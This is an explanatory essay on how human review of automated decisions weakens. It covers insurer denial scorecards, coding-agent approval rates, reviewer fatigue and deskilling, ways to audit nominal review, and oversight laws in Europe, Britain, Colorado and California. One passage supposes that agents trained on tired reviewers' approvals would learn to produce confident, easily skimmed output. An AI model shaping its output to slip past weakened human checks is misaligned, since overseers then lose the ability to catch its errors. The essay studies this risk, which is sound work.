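Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared. In the ten minutes one of them might spend on a file, a colleague working at the average speed could sign 500 denials. A doctor who opened files would fall to the bottom of the scorecard, even if all her objections were correct.

Reviewers have reasons to agree with the machine even when no scorecard tracks their decisions. A reviewer who approves its output usually only has to click, while one who rejects it may have to write down her reasons and defend them to a manager. She can also point out that the software made the same mistake if she approves a wrong decision, but if she overrides a right one, the mistake is hers alone. A reviewer who is only slightly unsure therefore has good reason to agree, whatever she would have decided without the machine. This pressure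 adds to automation bias, since it affects even a reviewer who suspects that the machine is wrong.

Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands, often ask their users for permission before acting. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of these requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

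The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were not simply giving up on oversight. Many had apparently moved from being in the loop, where they approved each step, to being on the loop, where they watched for trouble. That may be the better use of their attention. But the figures come from the company that sells the agent, and people who stay with it for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. The 93 percent figure also does not show how many of the approved requests a careful user would have refused.

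### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The user of an agent has to pursue her own task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and correct. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. After many similar requests, she develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying attention to what she approves. She also takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, she practises the underlying work less and becomes worse at judging it.

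*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines the work of people who run automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice, yet has to step in during the unusual emergencies that demand the most skill. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her time had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

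Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, developers may train agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even less careful. The danger is plausible, but they have not measured it.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but people show some signs of adapting. Experienced users of Anthropic's agent interrupt it more, and the reviewers He and colleagues studied gave AI-written changes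 slightly more attention than other changes.

The argument also combines fatigue and deskilling, which differ in how long they last. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, and a manager can notice that she is tired. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task because a machine usually does it, takes longer to develop and longer to reverse. Much of the evidence Mitchell and her co-authors cite for lasting harm is from self-reports and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

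Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made a more direct measurement in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

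A drop of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. It compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The results cover only 19 experienced doctors over a short time, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. The study also measured how well doctors find adenomas themselves, which may differ from how well they notice an AI's mistakes. Still, a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone is probably less able to notice when the AI misses one.

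### Where the next reviewers come from

Experienced reviewers might keep their skills, yet retire without anyone to replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "missing junior loop". Junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing routine work alongside experts. When AI does the routine work, a firm saves money now but trains fewer of the people it will need to check AI later. The model describes how experience changes over time:

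`dS_nm/dt = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S_nm`

Here `S_nm` is the stock of experience, `T_e` is time in education, `T_m` is time doing real work and `T_sim` is time practising in simulations. The fidelity `σ`, between 0 and 1, measures how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. `γ` is the importance of theory relative to practice, `δ` scales how quickly people learn, and `d` is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date.

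Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so that `γ` is 0.5, and AI cuts trainees' real work from 20 hours a week to five. With the same education and no simulation, the stock of experience eventually settles at half its former level. If simulation teaches half as much per hour as real work, trainees would need 30 hours a week of it to make up for the 15 they lost. With perfect simulation they would need only 15, but somebody would have to pay for those hours, which used to produce work the firm could sell.

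The decline would also be slow. If experience fades at 5 percent a year, a profession in this position would still have about 80 percent of its original stock after ten years. At that pace, a firm might notice the savings long before the loss. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a related danger, that AI's steady output hides a firm's loss of the skill to review it, though the paper is a conceptual argument without new data.

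The result depends on the assumption that people build expertise through routine work. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) makes the same assumption and predicts that fields that lose entry-level work first will later have mid-career staff who are worse at evaluating work. It also identifies economic models that don't predict this. In one, people's knowledge is fixed and firms only reassign it. In another, people invest in knowledge separately from routine work, and automation may even give them more reason to learn how to handle exceptions. The prediction can be tested only after a generation of juniors has reached mid-career.

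Early evidence suggests that entry-level work is disappearing. In interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior software engineers described using AI for tasks they would once have given to juniors. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" one asked. But an engineer at a large company with formal training programmes said that juniors there did much the same work as before. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the task required judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers were reporting what they would do, but if they act on it, some juniors will still learn on these more complex tasks. They may have to start them without the simpler practice that used to come first.

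### Who takes the blame

A reviewer with too many cases and fading skills still has her name on the decision. Like the captain of the USS John McCain, she is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one of its cases. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room indicator showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

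The prospect of blame can make a reviewer more careful only if she controls how long she spends on each case. A doctor who expects to answer for each denial has a reason to open the file, but Cigna's scorecards rewarded speed. A reviewer who can't slow down has to accept the risk of blame or leave the job.

Blaming the reviewer also weakens her employer's incentive to fix the problem, because the firm bears less of the harm when she absorbs part of the penalty. Courts don't always allow this. The doctors' names were on Cigna's denial letters, and ProPublica published some of them, which may have hurt the doctors' reputations. But the defendants in the California case are Cigna companies, so the firm whose executives designed the process would pay any damages.

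### Telling nominal review from effective review

Mitchell and her co-authors propose several ways to detect failing oversight, including checking how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the machine, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. A worrying result on any of these checks can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign of nominal review | Innocent explanation |
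|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter, or take no longer for harder cases | Practice or better tools have made reviewers faster |
| Overrides become rarer, especially late in a shift or under a heavy workload | The machine has improved, or the later cases are easier |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information when stakes rise | The file already contains what they need |
| Appeals succeed often | People appeal mainly when they have a strong case |
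| Reviewers miss errors that someone planted to test them | The planted errors do not resemble real ones |

Reading a file takes a minimum amount of time, so an auditor can use review times to identify nominal reviews without knowing whether the denials were right. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, for example. But a long review time proves little, since a reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else.

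Successful appeals are harder to interpret. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica later reported on, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers raised concerns that PXDX was leaving patients with bills their insurance should have paid. She cited figures for a different kind of denial, refusals to approve treatment in advance, about 80 percent of which were overturned. Cigna had estimated that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. If 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would reverse 4 percent of its PXDX denials. An auditor who looked only at that reversal rate might conclude that the system was 96 percent accurate, although nobody had reexamined the 95 percent of denials that patients didn't appeal.

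A low override rate can be a sign that review has become a formality, but it is easy to misread because it also depends on how often the machine errs. Suppose two reviewers each correct one decision in a thousand. If the first reviewer's machine errs once in a thousand decisions, she catches every error, while a second reviewer whose machine errs ten times in a thousand catches only a tenth of them. A falling rate is also ambiguous. Reviewers may have stopped checking carefully, or the firm may have used their corrections to train the machine, leaving fewer errors to override.

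An auditor can tell the two reviewers apart by planting errors in their queues. If each queue contains 20 planted errors, the first reviewer should catch nearly all of them and the second about two. The test works only while reviewers can't recognise the planted cases, and it covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that it is also a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use the results to punish a reviewer who misses errors because she has only 1.2 seconds for each case.

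## Requirements that were repealed, narrowed or kept

Cigna's doctors stopped opening files even though the law requiring their review stayed the same. Legislatures also change the laws themselves. If the cost argument is right, they will face the most pressure to weaken the requirements that cost the most to obey, and little pressure to repeal those that people can meet just by signing.

A requirement can meet four fates, and some have met more than one:

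- Repeal: a legislature, or the parties to a contract, end the rule.
- Narrowing: the rule stays in force, but an exception or a definition takes decisions out of it.
- Removal without legal authority: an organisation takes people out of a process although the law has not changed.
- Survival: the rule stays in force and still binds.

### The word "solely"

Europe's main oversight requirement goes back to a French law of 1978, which forbade public bodies and firms to base a decision about someone solely on an automated profile. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary,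 a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" has probably helped the rule last, because it gives firms a cheap way to avoid the rule. If a bank's software rejects a loan and a clerk confirms the rejection, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. In 2018, European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines under which a token gesture does not count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, when it found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud.

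Later that year the EU Court of Justice ruled on another way to avoid the requirement, in which one company scores a person and another makes the decision. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. On that reading, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had made no decision, and the lender might have a clerk in the process and did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

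The court rejected this reading on December 7, 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a clerk mostly follows it. The court did not define "strongly", and it left a German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. Still, the ruling made the rule stricter without any change to its wording, and gave lenders and credit agencies a new reason to want that wording changed.

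In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of cases in which firms may use them. A firm could also justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulators had read the existing text more strictly, reasoning that automation is hardly necessary when a person could decide instead. The proposal would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

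### From a prohibition to a request

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. Firms and public bodies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person affected and let them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers presented the change as a way to encourage innovation and growth.

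The same act made the definition of human review stricter, while reducing the number of decisions that need it. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a firm can no longer avoid the rule with a perfunctory click.

A legislature might find this exchange attractive because it lowers the cost of review. If 5 percent of the imaginary insurer's customers asked for a ten-minute review (the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal), the insurer would spend an average of $0.33 a claim, compared with $6.67 for reviewing every claim. At that price, lawmakers can demand careful review without provoking much opposition. But nobody would look at the other 95 percent of claims. The people who ask for a review are those who know about the right and have time to use it, and they are not necessarily the ones the software wronged.

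The EU has delayed its stricter rule, Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. It was due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that an amending regulation has moved the main duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems that fall under EU product legislation. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards firms would use to show compliance were late. That is a plausible reason for a 16-month delay, and the oversight duty remains. However, Article 14 has not yet applied to developers of hiring systems, so it provides no evidence about whether a demanding rule lasts once firms have to pay for it.

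### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has passed two laws with a right to human review, and repealed the first before it took effect. That act, passed in 2024, would have let people appeal a harmful AI-assisted decision in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. The appeal would have had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless the delay would harm the person. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it.

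Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, 2026, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 on May 7, and the House passed it by 57 to 6 two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Elon Musk's company xAI was already challenging the 2024 act in federal court, and the US Department of Justice had joined the case in April. The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but it was not the only cause, because a working group had also drafted a replacement.

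Under the new act, a person who receives an adverse decision can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 wording was "technically feasible", which would rarely have let a company refuse, since it can nearly always find someone able to read a file. Now a company can refuse because the review costs too much. The National Law Review (2026) notes that an employer may not have to reconsider a rejected applicant once it has filled the job.

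When a review does take place, the new act expects more of it. In the version that the Senate approved on May 6, which appears in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in conducting such reviews
- not default to the system's output
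- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it.

This comes close to a legal definition of effective oversight. Like Britain, Colorado described the reviewer better but weakened the duty to provide one.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on November 19. According to The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company deciding whether to refuse a human review may weigh the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. It must support a refusal with specific evidence. That burden will deter some casual refusals, but the cost and staffing factors may favour companies more as automation spreads. If AI makes a decision almost free, a human review will look expensive by comparison, and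 if a profession trains fewer juniors, qualified reviewers will be hard to find. A firm could cut its reviewers to save money and later cite the shortage to justify refusing reviews, unless the attorney general rejects that excuse when the firm caused the shortage.

Colorado avoided the weakness of "solely" in Article 22, which lets a firm gain by claiming that a person took part. Its law applies when the software's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Employers therefore get no exemption for having a person look at every output, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The adopted rules go further by presuming that a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer saw it before or while deciding, according to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). An employer can rebut the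 presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

Business groups opposed this presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption, allow at least twelve months for compliance and estimate what compliance would cost. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw's objection that this promise is not binding is fair, and the consumers whom the law is supposed to protect cannot rely on it either.

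#### Exemptions and enforcement

The act's exceptions cover some of the decisions that gave human review its worst reputation. The Senate's text counts claims handling as insurance, but it treats insurers as compliant if an existing Colorado law on algorithms in insurance applies to them. It also exempts most organisations covered by federal health privacy law, a group that includes health insurers. At least one of these provisions would probably put Cigna's PXDX outside the right to review. The text also excludes fraud-prevention technology, which might exempt a system like Michigan's MIDAS.

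The legislature also dropped much of the 2024 act's oversight of whole systems. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the repealed requirements, including annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Colorado kept the review of individual decisions, which is worse than system-wide oversight at finding errors that many decisions share.

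Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The Senate's text set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Department of Law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. In most cases, a company gets 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. Under an April 27 court order that both sides agreed to, the attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs earlier than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law.

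Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI might not make that request, for which it has 28 days from the adoption of the rules. That would be until December 17. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 either way. If xAI does file, companies could refuse every request for review for weeks or months, and the state could never penalise them for those refusals under the act.

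### What California cut to get a law

California's SB 947 follows an earlier "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal. Newsom complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Industry groups had argued that it could cost employers more than $1 billion, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

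Senator McNerney returned in 2026 with a bill that no longer made employers warn workers before using such software, a change that Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) links to the veto. It applied to discipline and dismissal and added a ban on software that predicts what workers will do. The legislature then cut it further, as the successive versions on the website CalMatters Digital Democracy show:

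| Earlier versions of SB 947 | Final law |
|---|---|
| A worker could sue for damages | The bill no longer gives workers this right |
| The Labor Commissioner had to enforce the law | The Labor Commissioner may enforce it |
| It covered "deactivation", such as removal from a delivery app | It covers discipline and termination |
| It protected "workers" | It protects "employees" |
| Workers could get a copy of 12 months of their data | Employees can get a description of their data |
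| Employers had to give notice if software assisted the decision | Employers must give notice if they relied primarily on software |

The change from "workers" to "employees" probably excludes many people who drive or deliver for apps, since California generally treats them as independent contractors. These are also the workers software is most likely to dismiss, as the Uber case in Amsterdam illustrates. The law also exempts some defence and aviation work, and a union can waive all of it in a collective agreement that includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

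The reviewer's task also became easier. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) described a bill that required "independent verification" of the software's output. Under the final text, a human must "corroborate" the decision but may use the same data the software used. If those data are wrong, for example because a faulty time clock missed an employee's shifts, a reviewer who consults nothing else will confirm the error.

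One strong provision survived. Once someone shows that software played a part in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. This provision, which resembles Colorado's presumption, could matter a great deal in court, but an employee who cannot sue under the act must first persuade an official to take the case.

The cuts in the version Newsom signed fit the cost argument fairly well. Legislators removed the provisions that would have exposed employers to lawsuits, paperwork and claims from app workers, and kept a review that a manager could complete in a few minutes. But Newsom also objected to SB 7 for reasons other than cost, such as its failure to address specific misuse, and some of the cuts may have just made the law clearer.

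### How Australia removed its human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an organisation can remove people from a process without a change in the law. Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, bases each fortnight's benefit on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office had records of people's annual earnings. When the two sets of records disagreed, Centrelink's officers could investigate, for example by asking employers for payslips. They had time for about 20,000 cases a year, but there were some 300,000 mismatches.

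The government announced a cheaper method in its 2015 budget. By late 2016 it was using an automated system to contact about 20,000 people a week and ask them to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If someone did not respond or had no records, the system divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job, claimed benefits for the second half and correctly reported that she was earning nothing. The system would spread the A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits and would receive a demand for repayment.

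The scheme was meant to save money by removing officers, but it ended up costing far more than it was worth. The government unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid after the government conceded the case. The government later refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

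A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way would need a change in the law, but that the proposal ministers approved omitted this warning. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing debts under the scheme. It recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

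Australian law required the agency to base debts on actual fortnightly income, but it did not require an officer to check each debt. Officers had determined that income as a matter of practice, so managers could end the human check on their own. An explicit requirement would have made this harder, though officials who ignored legal advice about the calculation might also have ignored advice that officers had to check the debts.

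Objections from people within the system did not stop it. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the debts were wrong. From that year, members of an appeals tribunal overturned debts because averages did not prove what anyone had earned. The department did not appeal these decisions, so there was no public ruling, and it kept raising debts in the same way. The tribunal members' oversight was effective in the cases they saw, but protecting everybody else took a court case.

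### Rules that keep a person on the job

Staffing requirements have a longer history, so it is easier to see how they end. In Britain, the Locomotives Act of 1865 required a crew of at least three for a steam vehicle on the road. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and carriage drivers. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag from the national rule and cut the distance to 20 yards. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons.

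The walker made some sense in front of a heavy, slow engine that frightened horses, but he made a motor car useless by holding it to walking pace. By the 1890s, when French and German firms were already selling cars, the delay he caused cost far more than his wage.

American railway firemen lost their main task when diesels replaced steam locomotives, because a diesel has no boiler fire to tend. In 1937 the railways nevertheless agreed with the unions to employ firemen on most diesels, and several states had laws that required full crews. The unions argued that a second person in the cab kept a lookout. The railways, which were losing freight to lorries, called the job featherbedding. To prevent a national strike, Congress imposed arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The dispute continued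 until a 1972 agreement let most of the remaining jobs disappear as their holders left.

#### Two states and their petrol pumps

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, both citing safety. By a common account, New Jersey's station owners also wanted to stop a competitor who was undercutting them with self-service pumps. Drivers elsewhere have filled their own tanks for decades without frequent fires, so the safety argument is now weak.

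New Jersey still bans self-service petrol. A Rutgers-Eagleton poll in 2022 found that nearly three quarters of residents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol, and few politicians want to repeal the ban. Oregon began making exceptions to its own ban in 2015, when it allowed self-service at night in thinly populated counties, and it later extended the hours. Officials also suspended the ban during heatwaves and the pandemic. In August 2023, when stations were short of staff, the state legalised self-service everywhere. Stations in the more populous counties must still provide attendants for at least half of their pumps.

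The two states are worth comparing because their rules were so similar. Neither faced much outside competition, since few drivers will cross a state line to fill a tank, and station owners in both had long supported the ban. Oregon's exceptions probably explain why the outcomes differed. They let drivers and legislators see that self-service did no obvious harm, and each exception made the next easier to justify.

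#### Pilots, train crews and lorry drivers

Airliners have kept two pilots, but many jets once also needed a flight engineer to manage the engines and other systems. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new, more automated jets, and the engineer's job gradually disappeared despite opposition from pilots. Some manufacturers and airlines have since explored leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. In 2025 a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two.

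A crash can also produce a staffing rule that does not last. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, the European agency recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant had to step in when a pilot left. The agency relaxed the recommendation in 2016, and German airlines abandoned the practice in 2017. They argued that it did not improve safety and created new risks because the cockpit door opened more often.

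The US rule on train crews has changed with the administration. In 2013 a train that its one-person crew had parked for the night rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. US regulators proposed a minimum of two crew members in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019, and adopted a two-person rule with some exceptions in April 2024, after a court had rejected the withdrawal. The evidence for the rule was weaker than the disaster suggested. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. The 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, revived support for the rule, although that train had three people aboard.

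California's legislature twice voted to require a human operator in heavy self-driving lorries, but Governor Newsom vetoed both bills, in 2023 and 2024. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and the company Aurora began hauling freight there without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the cab because the lorry's manufacturer asked it to. No law required that person to be there, so Aurora and the manufacturer could agree to remove them.

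Newsom's decisions fit the cost argument. He rejected a rule that would have made companies pay a worker for every driverless lorry, and signed a rule on dismissals that employers can satisfy with a short review. He also had other reasons, including his view that state regulators were already dealing with driverless lorries.

### What the lasting rules have in common

The table compares the staffing rules by who supported them and how easily business could move to competitors that did not have to follow them.

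| Rule | Main supporters | Outside competition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ahead of road vehicles, Britain | Few by the 1890s | Foreign carmakers | Ended for light vehicles in 1896 |
| Firemen on diesels, US | Unions | Lorries | Mostly ended between 1963 and 1972 |
| Petrol attendants, New Jersey | Station owners, most drivers | Little | Kept since 1949 |
| Petrol attendants, Oregon | Station owners, until staff became scarce | Little | Narrowed from 2015, ended as a general rule in 2023 |
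| Two airline pilots | Pilots' unions, regulators | Little, because the rule is nearly universal | Kept |
| Two-person train crews, US | Unions | Lorries | Adopted in 2024 after one withdrawal |
| Operators in driverless lorries, California | Unions | Firms in states such as Texas | Vetoed twice |

Organised supporters seem to help a rule survive, but they are not enough. The firemen's union was powerful and still lost, though only after decades and with good terms for its members. This is worrying for oversight requirements, because the people they protect are rarely organised. Pilots know that a one-pilot rule would threaten their jobs, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software may never learn that a careful reviewer would have approved it. SB 947 had union support because it protects employees, and no comparable group speaks for rejected borrowers.

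Rules also seem to last longer when competitors must follow them too. The two-pilot rule costs airlines far more than a petrol attendant costs a filling station, yet it has lasted, in part because an airline's rivals also pay for a second pilot. This is evidence against a simple version of the cost argument, that the most expensive rules are always repealed first. It also supports the view of Kulveit and colleagues that much depends on how many countries adopt a rule.

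Accidents have a large but unreliable effect on support for these requirements. They helped supporters of train crew rules make their case even when a larger crew might not have helped, but the rule adopted after the Germanwings crash lapsed within about two years. Oversight requirements may benefit less from such events, because oversight failures are usually scattered across many separate cases. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people through individual letters, and the government took about four years to stop it.

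These generalisations rest on a biased set of cases. People remember the red flag rule because it came to look absurd, and the two-pilot rule because the argument over it continues. A requirement that firms obeyed for 50 years without dispute, or that a legislature deleted in a long bill, leaves little record. Nobody knows how many staffing rules there have been, so the famous ones can't show what share survives. Each case also had several causes, and with only seven rules in the table, almost any explanation would fit some of them.

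The history of oversight requirements is too short to fill the gap. Apart from the European rule, most of the requirements discussed here date from the 2020s, and several have yet to take effect. The older staffing rules also concerned machines that could do a job but not check it. A better test would follow every requirement that one jurisdiction adopted in a given period, including the obscure ones. Someone could start with Green's 41 policies and check in ten years which are still in force and what the reviewers are doing.

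## Whether legally required jobs preserve workers' economic power

A lasting staffing rule keeps somebody in a job, but it doesn't necessarily preserve that person's bargaining power. Whether it does depends on why the job exists. A crane driver's job is needed if no machine can do the work, and protected if a machine could do it but a law or contract forbids the employer from using one.

When a port can't run without drivers, a strike stops it, and a government that bans the strike still needs people to unload the ships. If machines could do the work but the law requires human drivers, a strike stops the port only while the rule is enforced. The owner may have a machine ready and need only an emergency exemption, a favorable court ruling or a new law to switch it on, much as Oregon let motorists fill their own tanks during heatwaves. Workers in legally protected jobs can therefore bargain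 only as long as they have enough political support to keep the rule.

### Wages when machines can do nearly everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with two main assumptions: AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing without limit. The model also assumes competitive markets, so workers and owners of computers earn what their labor and machines add to output.

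The model separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the supply of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it and without its price rising excessively. Restrepo gives energy, logistics and policing as possible examples of bottleneck work, and crafts, hospitality and the work of judges as possible examples of supplementary work.

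In the long run, computers do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker who competes with computers then earns:

`wage = A × CEU`

`CEU` is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work that person can do, and `A` is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. People who do supplementary work that computers have not taken over earn less than `A` times `CEU`, because otherwise it would pay to automate their work too. Wages stay positive but stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion people would then supply about one part in 10^26 of all computing power. The second estimate is very speculative, but people's share of computing power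 tends to zero in any economy where computing power keeps growing.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier conclusion about wages. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of complexity, and the economy needs a mix of all tasks. Wages can rise for a long time because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But once machines can do everything, a worker earns only as much as one unit of machinery. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, a drop of almost two thirds. In the most aggressive scenario, machines can do every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three.

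Restrepo, by contrast, concludes that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the market must pay them at least that much. This argument can fail if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all, and in Korinek and Suh's model workers likewise earn the same after full automation as when machines could do nothing. Wages could therefore fall far below today's level without contradicting either result. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could recover from a collapse if AI speeds up research.

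However, a positive wage does not give workers bargaining power. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed."

Catalini and colleagues reply that people "will indeed be missed", because the real limit on growth is the cost of checking what AI does. If they are right, people will still be needed to check AI, direct it and accept liability for it. That depends on their disputed assumption that human checking will stay expensive and hard to replace.

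### Where a legal requirement enters

A law that reserves a task for people breaks Restrepo's first assumption, because no amount of computing power can then replace them. If the task is a bottleneck, its value rises as the economy grows, and the people allowed to do it can earn far more than the cost of the computing power that could otherwise do it. Workers gain less leverage when the reserved work is supplementary, because the economy can grow without more of it. Under Restrepo's tentative classification, dockworkers would gain more from a legal requirement than judges would.

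During the transition, workers whose skills AI cannot yet replicate can earn a large premium even without a legal requirement, but the premium disappears once AI can do all of their tasks. A law requiring human workers would extend the premium for as long as the law stayed in force. If a legislature repealed it after AI could do the whole job, wages would immediately fall to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

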